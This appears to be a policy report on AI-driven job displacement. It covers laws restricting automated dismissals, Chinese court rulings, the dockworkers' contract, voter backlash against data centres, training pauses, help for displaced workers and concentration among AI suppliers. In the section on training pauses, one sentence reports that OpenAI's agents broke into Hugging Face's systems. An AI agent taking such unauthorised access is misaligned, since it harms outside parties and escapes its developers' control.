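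From July 2027, the best known of these laws, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). This protects workers from faulty automated scores, but ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) points out that they can still lose their jobs to AI as long as a person makes the decision. The law therefore does very little to delay displacement.

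### Dismissal after replacement by AI

Chinese courts have made it more expensive for companies to dismiss workers replaced by AI. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of a quality assurance supervisor in Hangzhou, surnamed Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month. When AI models took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan.

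Chinese law allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The court ruled that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, and that the offer of another post was unreasonable because of the pay cut. Arbitrators in Beijing had reached a similar decision in 2025. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that they saw the switch to AI as a business choice, not an event outside the company's control.

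These rulings mainly move income to people who already have jobs. WWNO's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that a graphic designer in Guangzhou who had received 41,000 yuan in severance won another 35,000. The judge wrote that employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees", and that they should offer another position or training first. Retraining could offset disruption from AI, but the designer received money instead.

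A single payment does little to deter a firm from automating. The company's offer to Zhou equalled about a year of his salary. Even if it had to pay double, the saved wages would cover the payment in 25 months, not counting the cost of the AI. Enforcement is weak too. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The government also wants firms to adopt AI quickly.

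Limits on dismissal do not protect people who are never hired, and the employment gap among young Americans comes from reduced hiring. They could widen such a gap, because an employer who expects to automate a job has more reason to leave it unfilled if dismissing workers is expensive.

From January 2027, California's SB 951 will require employers to state in layoff notices when automation is wholly or substantially the cause, and to name the job functions it is taking over, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The notices will help researchers count layoffs, but they too will miss jobs that employers leave unfilled.

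### The dockworkers' contract

Workers with enough bargaining power can restrict automation without a law. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a *Master Contract* with USMX, the port employers' alliance, that runs from October 2024 to September 2030. The contract states that "there shall be no fully-automated terminals developed" and defines full automation as "devoid of human interaction". It also rules out remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes.

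The union can negotiate over lesser changes but cannot veto them. An employer that wants new technology must give notice and negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and an arbitrator then makes a binding decision. The procedure takes about seven months plus the hearings. An employer that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into the local workers' royalty fund.

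For newly installed yard cranes, the contract also requires at least one operator per machine while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. A staffing ratio protects more jobs than a signature rule, because one person can't cover ten machines. But the number of workers per container can still fall. If better software let 16 cranes do the work of 20, the terminal would need 16 operators instead of 20.

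Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* contrasts East Coast ports with the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, where autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced operators. East Coast employers could propose the same in 2030, so the ban on full automation only delays it. But if 2.5 per cent of dockworkers retire each year, about 15 per cent will have left by then, and ports could cut their workforces by that much without dismissing anyone.

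The contract also compensates workers for earlier automation. Shipping containers eliminated much of the work of loading loose cargo, and since 1960 employers have paid royalties on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. These now include $2 a ton for extra wages and $1 a ton for health care, or $60 for a container holding 20 tons. The royalties transfer money from shipping companies and their customers to the remaining dockworkers, but people who would have become dockworkers without containers get nothing.

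### What delay costs patients and customers

Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Under the Illinois act, a therapist with a long waiting list can't offer her clients a supervised AI to talk to between sessions. But the act exempts "self-help materials" that don't claim to be therapy, and people can still discuss their problems with a general chatbot at home, so some may end up using AI without professional supervision.

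In the January 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient and blames most of it on dysfunction in the industry. A trial with 3,000 patients would cost $1.5 billion instead of $30 million. Even if AI proposed many more drugs, companies would test only those that could earn back that cost.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn from it. Suppose a diagnostic AI would save 200 lives a year if it works and cause 100 deaths a year if it doesn't, and a one-year trial would show which is true. If doctors would otherwise take ten years to notice a failure, skipping the trial could lead to 1,000 deaths. The trial is worth the wait unless the tool has more than a five in six chance of working. If doctors would take only one year to notice, the trial is worthwhile only if that chance is below one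 in three. A year's delay without testing would forgo the same benefit without showing whether the tool works.

### Whether the restrictions will last

The main reason to expect restrictions to last is that each protected worker has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule keeps 10,000 people in jobs that pay $60,000 a year and costs six million customers $100 a year each. Both groups have $600 million a year at stake, but each worker has 600 times as much to lose as each customer. Workers also have unions and professional bodies to speak for them, and voters' worries about AI give politicians a reason to listen. Lawsuits and news stories about serious AI mistakes strengthen the case for keeping a person in charge.

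Some restrictions have lasted a long time. Dourado notes that supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years, and that the Biden administration opposed removing even one person from freight train crews.

Firms can often avoid such restrictions by moving the work elsewhere. At least 26 states have less prescriptive rules for autonomous vehicles than California, and many Californian companies tested their trucks in states such as Texas. The Illinois act covers "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from an online service based on another continent. Informal use is even harder to police. A lawyer can have a chatbot draft her advice and sign it as her own without her client or professional body knowing.

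Rules also get weaker before they become law, while employers can still lobby. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a version of the No Robo Bosses Act that covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The version he signed a year later covers only disciplining and firing employees.

Governments can also postpone restrictions on AI before they take effect. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, including those that employers use to select and assess staff. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

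Restrictions are therefore most likely to last where the work must be done in a particular place, such as a port, or where customers need a document that only a licensed person can issue. But the signature example shows that such a licence can remain in force with very few people using it.

### Whether regulation can hold back growth

A rule can protect one occupation for decades but hardly slow the whole economy. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judge that regulation might delay explosive growth, by which they mean world output growing by about 30 per cent a year, but is "unlikely" to prevent it. They accept that advanced AI is easier to regulate because it depends on huge computing facilities, and that copyright law could restrict training data.

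Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Their main reason is that the rewards for allowing AI, or for evading the rules, would be enormous. A government that restricted AI would also worry about giving a military advantage to rivals that didn't.

Limits on large training runs would also become less effective as methods improved. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that computer vision algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's results with about a hundredth of the compute after five years. A fixed limit would then no longer cover most of the models it was meant to restrict, and a lower one would require governments to monitor far more computers.

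Another policy is to reserve some tasks for people by law, which creates a bottleneck. In a simple model used by Erdil and Besiroglu, AI does everything except a share *f* of tasks, and all the people and equipment it frees move to those remaining tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*². Output could therefore still rise 100-fold if laws reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, or fourfold if they reserved half. A fourfold rise over twenty years is about 7 per cent growth a year.

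Licences would reduce these gains because they also restrict who can move into the reserved work. If nobody could move into it, output would rise only tenfold in the first case and twofold in the second. Doubling over twenty years is 3.5 per cent a year, not far above ordinary growth. Regulation could therefore hold growth down, but only if it covered about half the economy and kept displaced workers out of the reserved work.

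As a historical parallel, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, where inspectors can visit workplaces such as hospitals and ports.

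Dourado argues that domestic rules already hold back much of the economy. Land-use policy limits housing, and new power lines and mines face years of permits and lawsuits. He expects AI to disrupt media, which has no such barriers, but he estimates that media makes up only about 2 per cent of world output.

However, the rules he describes mostly restrict what companies can build and don't dictate whom they employ. For example, a company waiting six years for permission to build a power line can replace its accountants with AI in the meantime.

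## Political opposition, deliberate slowing and help for workers

Laws and contracts that restrict AI need political support, and in 2026 many Americans turned against the AI industry. Opponents of a technology can resist it directly, for example by voting against the buildings it needs. Governments and developers can also deliberately slow its development, or governments can let it spread and compensate the people it harms. Resistance and slowing mostly delay disruption, while compensation can offset some of it.

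### An unpopular technology, but few single-issue voters

Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against AI companies, won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered, mainly because their questions differed. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* report results from NBC's exit poll. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a later poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm.

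| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC | AI's effect on society | Two thirds expect more harm than help |
| NBC | A new data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| NBC | How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI, the lowest of all options |

In the CBS News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a major factor. That is fairly low, since about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and about as many did of the cost of living. Voters could call several issues major factors, but when they had to pick one issue, the economy came first.

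Opposition to data centres has grown quickly, though. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), reports two Emerson College polls in which opposition to data centres in or near people's own communities rose from 42 per cent in December 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. Support fell only from 33 to 27 per cent. The share of people with no opinion fell from 25 to 10 per cent, which matches most of the increase in opposition.

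Many people also expect AI to eliminate jobs. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, cites a poll in which 70 per cent of Americans feared that AI would reduce job opportunities, at a time when unemployment was only 4.1 per cent.

### Forty votes against data centres

On the day of the midterms, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Many of these measures were modest, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. Five were complete bans, twelve were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums, and nine had no legal force. Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, passed 21 of the successful restrictions, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's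 *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

Jobs do not seem to be most opponents' main concern. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports on a survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental harm came up most often, at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15 per cent, distrust of AI and its industry at 13 per cent, and utility bills at 10 per cent. A local ban deals with noise and water use far better than it protects jobs, because employers can use data centres in other states or countries.

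If enough places refused data centres, however, compute would become scarcer. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* says existing sites would gain value and their owners might charge higher rents. In the earlier example of a five-hour task, the price of compute had to triple before the firm went back to using a person. Local bans are unlikely to raise the price nearly that much, so they would stop firms from replacing people for a while mainly in tasks that AI does only slightly more cheaply.

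State-wide restrictions could have a larger effect. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction and won. In Ohio, campaigners are collecting signatures for a constitutional ban on large data centres.

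### What the election money bought

Two networks with opposing aims for AI regulation spent heavily on the midterms. Public First, funded by Amodei and other AI safety advocates, supports stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, supports lighter federal rules and spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future.

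These win rates are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Shortly before the election, The Intercept published an analysis showing that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned donation of another $25 million to Leading the Future.

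It is also hard to tell how much AI helped the Democrats. In the Talking Points Memo survey, people who opposed data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 to 25 per cent, and opposition still predicted support for Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But only 38 per cent of voters approved of President Trump, and people who dislike him may also dislike an industry he promotes. Changing position on data centres didn't reliably help candidates either. Both Abbott and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, became more sceptical before the election, as Mills notes, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

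Public hostility to AI may not lead to strong federal rules. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at any one of these stages. This makes industry money more useful for blocking laws than for passing them. A local ballot measure faces none of these obstacles, which helps explain why opposition to AI has achieved more in town elections than in Congress.

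### The Luddites and an Austrian reactor

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke knitting frames and other machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly because employers were using them to cut pay and replace skilled workers. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and dozens of people were hanged or sent to penal colonies. The employers kept the machines. Most Luddites couldn't vote, so they had little influence over Parliament, which sided with their employers.

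Opposition has worked better where people could vote and the technology needed a large, visible site. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The station never produced electricity, and Austria banned nuclear power. But the country kept trading electricity with neighbours that run reactors.

Voters can refuse a data centre in their town, as they can a power station, but they have no similar vote on what software employers use, such as AI that processes an insurer's claims. Opposition to data centres is therefore likely to have more influence over where they are built than over who loses work.

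### Whether a training pause can slow job losses

AI developers also slowed some of their own work in 2026, but for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time without a fixed end date. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

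Amodei wanted slowing to become more systematic. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The US government has shown no interest in slowing down. Trump said that month that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

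A pause of a few weeks has almost no effect on employment. It delays the next model by about the length of the pause, while employers keep adopting existing models. At the adoption speed estimated earlier from Census figures, the share of US firms using AI rises by about 0.4 percentage points in two weeks.

A much longer pause, in which every leading developer in the world stopped improving its models for two years, could delay some job losses. If the failure rate on office tasks would otherwise have halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, it would stay at its present level instead of falling by 39 to 47 per cent. Work that only more reliable AI could do would be safe for about two more years. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers and 200 lost jobs, 50 people would retire in that time, so the pause could prevent up to a quarter of the dismissals. But it would not protect workers whose tasks current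 models do well enough, and any developer that kept improving its models would shorten the delay.

Slowing development helps more with dangers that depend directly on what the best models can do, such as automated armies and mass surveillance. A pause that delayed these capabilities would give legislators more time to restrict their use, although two weeks is a short time for that too.

### Wage insurance, retraining and cash

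Governments can help displaced workers without slowing AI. If an accountant who earned $80,000 loses her job and finds work at $50,000, wage insurance that covers half the loss pays her $15,000 a year, usually for a limited period. The payments begin only when she starts the new job, so she has a reason to take one quickly.

The United States has offered wage insurance to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The results are encouraging for experienced workers, as long as other jobs are available. Wage insurance doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

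Retraining works best when employers already need the skill. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that selected low-wage workers and trained them for jobs in particular industries. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent. An accountant who loses her job to AI has a much higher wage to recover, and she could spend two years learning a new job that AI then takes over.

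Giving workers cash doesn't require predicting which jobs will last. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt and colleagues studied a US trial that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. That is a drawback when employers need workers, but it would matter less if jobs were scarce. A trial of this size can't show what would happen if a whole country lost work at once.

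The main difficulty with paying everyone is the cost. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute estimates that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Yet the payments would replace only a fifth of the income of someone who lost a $60,000 job, and someone still in such a job would receive the same amount.

### Sperling's case for full employment

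Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments to aim for full employment and create jobs if AI eliminates too many. He grants that universal payments would share the gains from AI but sees four weaknesses in them:

1. They undervalue the dignity, purpose and social contact that people get from work.
2. They overlook how full employment raises wages and gives workers more power. An employer who can't easily replace staff has to treat them better.
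3. They would use up money that could pay for new jobs.
4. They miss the chance to employ people on urgent work, such as care.

The third point is strong when job losses are moderate. The $3.7 trillion in Bourne's estimate would pay 74 million people $50,000 each. Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which new jobs appear too slowly and about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any time. Giving them all public jobs at $50,000 a year would cost $150 billion a year in wages. Even if supervision and equipment doubled that, the total would be less than a tenth of the cost of the universal payment.

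Sperling's historical model is the New Deal of the 1930s. President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than employing them, but he chose jobs because he thought people needed self-respect as well as money. Sperling cites research finding that participants in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. This finding supports public employment, but it doesn't show that the jobs did more good than the same money would have done as cash.

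Public jobs also have to produce something people want. Care work is a good candidate because many people need more care and may prefer to receive it from a person. But a former lawyer may be a poor carer, and organizing millions of useful jobs is harder than sending payments. If AI and robots could do the work better, a public job would become an expensive way to provide an income, and its value would depend on whether the worker still found it meaningful.

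Neither party has an agreed plan. In the discussion Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said, "I don’t think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet."

### Do democracies correct themselves?

One reason for optimism is that democracies can respond to harm. If AI makes many people worse off, they may notice, vote for politicians who promise to help, and get new policies before the damage becomes permanent, though each of these steps could fail.

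Jobs that employers never advertise may go unnoticed, unlike a factory closing. Employment has declined in this less visible way among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who gets no reply to her applications can't tell whether the cause is AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate, and even researchers with millions of payroll records disagree about what caused the decline.

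However, fear of job losses could produce a political response before unemployment rises, which rarely happened with earlier technologies. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce job opportunities, partly because AI executives keep predicting it. So far, though, voters' most concrete action has been against data centres, which has little effect on hiring.

Political pressure also depends on where displaced workers live. If 3 million of them lived in just 20 congressional districts, each district would have about 150,000, and their job losses would dominate its representative's agenda. If they were spread evenly over all 435 districts, each would have about 7,000 among some 760,000 residents. They could still decide a close race, but only if they voted on the issue and agreed on a remedy.

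The response to Chinese imports shows how late a government can act. The worst job losses came between 2000 and 2007, but the United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods only in 2018, when few of the displaced workers could expect their old jobs back. A federal programme had offered retraining and income support to workers hurt by trade since 1962, but it reached only a small share of them, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

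Governments can move much faster in an obvious emergency. In March 2020, within weeks of the first Covid shutdowns, Congress approved payments to most households and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. A sudden wave of AI layoffs might produce a similar response. Governments would have more time to respond to gradual job losses but would be under less pressure to act, so their response may be weakest in the slow scenario, which otherwise looks safest for workers.

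Legislators could reduce this problem by agreeing on help in advance. Tawil argues that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which forecast of AI's effect on work is right, and *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues similarly. Bores has proposed an "AI Dividend" that would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. Choosing the indicators would be difficult. The unemployment rate would miss graduates who stay at university because they can't find work. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI would reflect the decline in hiring, but it might already have triggered payments for losses that AI didn't cause.

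## Market concentration among AI suppliers

How many people need such help also depends on what AI suppliers charge. Making services cheaper to provide can create jobs only if the savings reach customers, and an AI supplier with few competitors can keep most of the savings for itself.

In a concentrated market, a few sellers make most of the sales and can influence the price. Ownership is concentrated when a few people or firms own the assets that earn the income, which can happen even in a competitive market. For example, five AI companies could each have a fifth of the market and keep undercutting one another while the same ten investment funds owned most of the shares in all five. Customers would get low prices, but most of any profits would go to those ten funds.

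US antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Five equal firms score 2,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, but a high score doesn't prove that prices are too high. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. The score also depends on which products one counts as the same market.

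### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Chips are the most concentrated part of the supply chain. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The estimate leaves out other kinds of AI chip, such as the ones Google designs for itself. Nvidia relies on manufacturers and equipment makers that are close to monopolies themselves.

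Many AI developers and their customers rent chips from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 per cent of the worldwide cloud market in mid-2025.

Shares of the market for AI models have changed quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30 per cent. Two years later, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic. Its figures leave out consumer subscriptions, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The squares of the three later shares alone add up to a concentration score of 2,770.

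Far more companies sell AI applications, such as writing assistants and customer service tools, than sell the models behind them. But many of these applications depend on the same few models, as Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*.

### Why so few firms build frontier models

Leading AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional customer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and report that such spending has roughly tripled every year. At that pace, the compute to train a leading model in 2026 would cost almost $4 billion.

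How many developers can survive depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster. If customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year on training, the market can support three developers. If training costs then triple while that margin only doubles, the market can support two. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or sales will grow faster.

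A good model can also serve far more customers than a good lawyer can. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which AI agents bid for work. The more jobs an agent could do at once, the more work went to the agents with the best reputations. Work was spread much more evenly with 64 kinds of task instead of one, because agents could specialise. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that varied work leaves more room for competitors.

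Economists disagree about how much the leading AI supplier benefits from user data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a feedback loop in which a popular model collects more data, improves and attracts more users. The market tips towards monopoly if usage improves the model quickly enough relative to how fast old data lose value. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data are the main source of improvement. They also cite work by Gans showing that smaller firms can catch up if each additional batch of data helps less than the last.

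A developer can also use its best model to build the next one, which could turn a small lead into a large one unless further progress becomes much harder at the same time.

Some companies operate at several levels of the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into its office software. Such a company can favour its own products over those of competitors, but it can also lower prices. If a separate chip maker and model developer each add a 50 per cent markup, $20 of costs becomes a price of $30 and then $45. A single company that added the markup once would charge $30.

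### A task that costs $100 by hand and $20 with AI

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $20 when AI does it. If several suppliers offer equally good AI, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, so the price falls towards $20. A monopolist can charge $99, because the customer's only alternative is to pay a person $100. The worker loses the task in both cases. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gets a similar result in a formal model, where a monopolist's price for AI equals the wage of the workers it can replace.

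The price matters more for the work that remains. Suppose a law firm sells 1,000 contracts a year. Each takes two hours of drafting, which AI can do, and two hours of advice, which it can't. An hour of human work costs $50, the firm passes all its savings on to clients, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5.

| | Price of a contract | Contracts sold | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
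| AI drafts for $20 | $120 | 2,150 | 4,300 |
| AI drafts for $99 | $199 | 1,008 | 2,015 |

Human work increases by about 8 per cent at the competitive price but falls by half at the monopoly price. The increase depends on the people who drafted contracts being able to give advice instead. The technology is the same in both cases, but the monopolist keeps $79 of the $80 saving on each contract, so customers have almost no reason to buy more. In this example, the monopolist would charge less than $99 only if the elasticity were above 2.5.

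Athey and Scott Morton call a related result "double harm". In their model, a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist, and firms in one industry replace either all their less skilled workers or none. Displaced workers move into the rest of the economy, which lowers their pay there. If the monopolist then raises its price, the industry's products become more expensive, but no firm rehires people unless the price reaches the point where AI no longer saves money. The monopolist usually sets its price right at that point. The harm is smaller if the profits are spent in the country, as some would be in the United States.

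The monopolist in this model can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access. If that fee equals a firm's other fixed costs and national income stays the same, the industry can support only half as many firms. If half of all spending goes to the industry and the elasticity of substitution between its products is 3, the loss of variety alone makes people about 16 per cent worse off.

Competition among AI suppliers doesn't guarantee low prices for the public, since the firms that use AI can keep the savings instead of passing them on. A law firm with no local competitors could buy AI drafting for $20 and still charge clients $200. Somewhat reassuringly, Firooz (2026) predicts in an incomplete draft that wider use of AI will let smaller firms take customers from large ones.

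### When a high price keeps people in work

In the contract example, AI has the same cost advantage in every drafting task, so a price of $99 protects nobody who drafts. The result changes if some tasks are cheap to do by hand. Suppose five tasks cost $30, $50, $70, $90 and $110 by hand, and AI can do each for $20. The monopolist has to set one price for all five, just below what one of them costs by hand.

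| Price just under | Tasks AI takes over | Monopolist's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 1 | $90 |
| $90 | 2 | $140 |
| $70 | 3 | $150 |
| $50 | 4 | $120 |
| $30 | 5 | $50 |

The monopolist earns most by charging just under $70, so people keep the two tasks they do most cheaply. Competing suppliers would charge about $20, and AI would take all five tasks. AI would also take all five if the monopolist could charge a different price for each task, for example by selling separate products to lawyers and clerks, and the monopolist would then earn $250. A high price therefore protects workers only where AI's cost advantage varies between tasks and the supplier can't vary its prices to match.

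In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that monopoly protects workers. They model AI that could replace people in each of 525 US occupations at half the cost. Workers leave an occupation at only 4 per cent a year, so those who remain compete with the AI and their pay falls to the AI's price. A monopolist at first charges 32 per cent more than the AI costs to supply, which leaves workers with about two thirds of their old pay, compared with half under competition. Customers are worse off under monopoly, because output rises about 3.5-fold instead of eightfold.

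The protection weakens as AI gets cheaper. In the example where AI costs $20 and the wage is $100, Lehr and Restrepo's formula gives a price of about $30, so workers would still lose 70 per cent of their pay. Lehr and Restrepo assume a demand elasticity of 3, which means a low price brings in so many more customers that the monopolist earns more at $30 than at $99.

Lehr and Restrepo also calculate what a government would choose if it cared equally about overall welfare and stable wages. It would initially add 7 per cent to the cost of AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 per cent to the cost of AI that replaces the highest-paid, and would eventually add nothing. A monopolist's markup is much higher and doesn't fall as workers adjust. Lehr and Restrepo therefore argue against taxing AI to protect jobs where a monopolist already keeps the price of AI high.

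### How much competition there is

A few suppliers are enough for prices to fall. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, once workers have left the occupation, a single supplier charges 50 per cent above cost, two suppliers charge 20 per cent above, three charge 12.5 per cent and five charge 7 per cent. Increasing the number of suppliers from ten to 25 lowers the markup only from about 3 to 1 per cent. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds the same pattern. These results assume that suppliers don't agree to keep prices high.

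By this standard, developers of leading models compete strongly. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes. The top two models were so close that users would prefer the leader only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought developers were barely covering their running costs.

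The lead among AI suppliers still changes hands. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Token prices also fell sharply that summer, as Flight reported.

Low prices today could also be an early step toward monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet companies lost money for years before a few survivors dominated their markets and raised prices. A developer that sells below cost may be hoping to do the same.

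Open-weight models make it harder for a few suppliers to dominate the market. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

A somewhat worse free model can limit prices sharply. If an open-weight model could do the $100 task for $35, including extra checking, the supplier of a closed model that didn't need the checking could charge at most $35, rather than $99. For work that only the newest model can do, the supplier could still charge nearly the full human cost, but only until open-weight models caught up. Open-weight competition would then delay the pass-through of savings to customers by months, rather than let suppliers withhold them permanently.

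Competition from open-weight models depends on somebody continuing to pay for training and publish the weights. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, but a company's reasons for giving models away can change. Everyone who runs an open-weight model also needs chips. If $9 of the $20 cost of a task is the chip maker's markup, competition among model developers can't remove that $9.

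### Acquisitions, refusals to supply and antitrust

Large companies can weaken competition by buying the firms that others depend on. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. A company can also absorb a competitor without formally buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology.

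A supplier can also refuse to sell. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to cut off the coding tool Cursor after its purchase by SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. Cursor can use other companies' models, so one refusal does limited damage while several good models are available. If there were only one leading supplier, a refusal could ruin a business.

Some of these ties have loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now also offers GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud.

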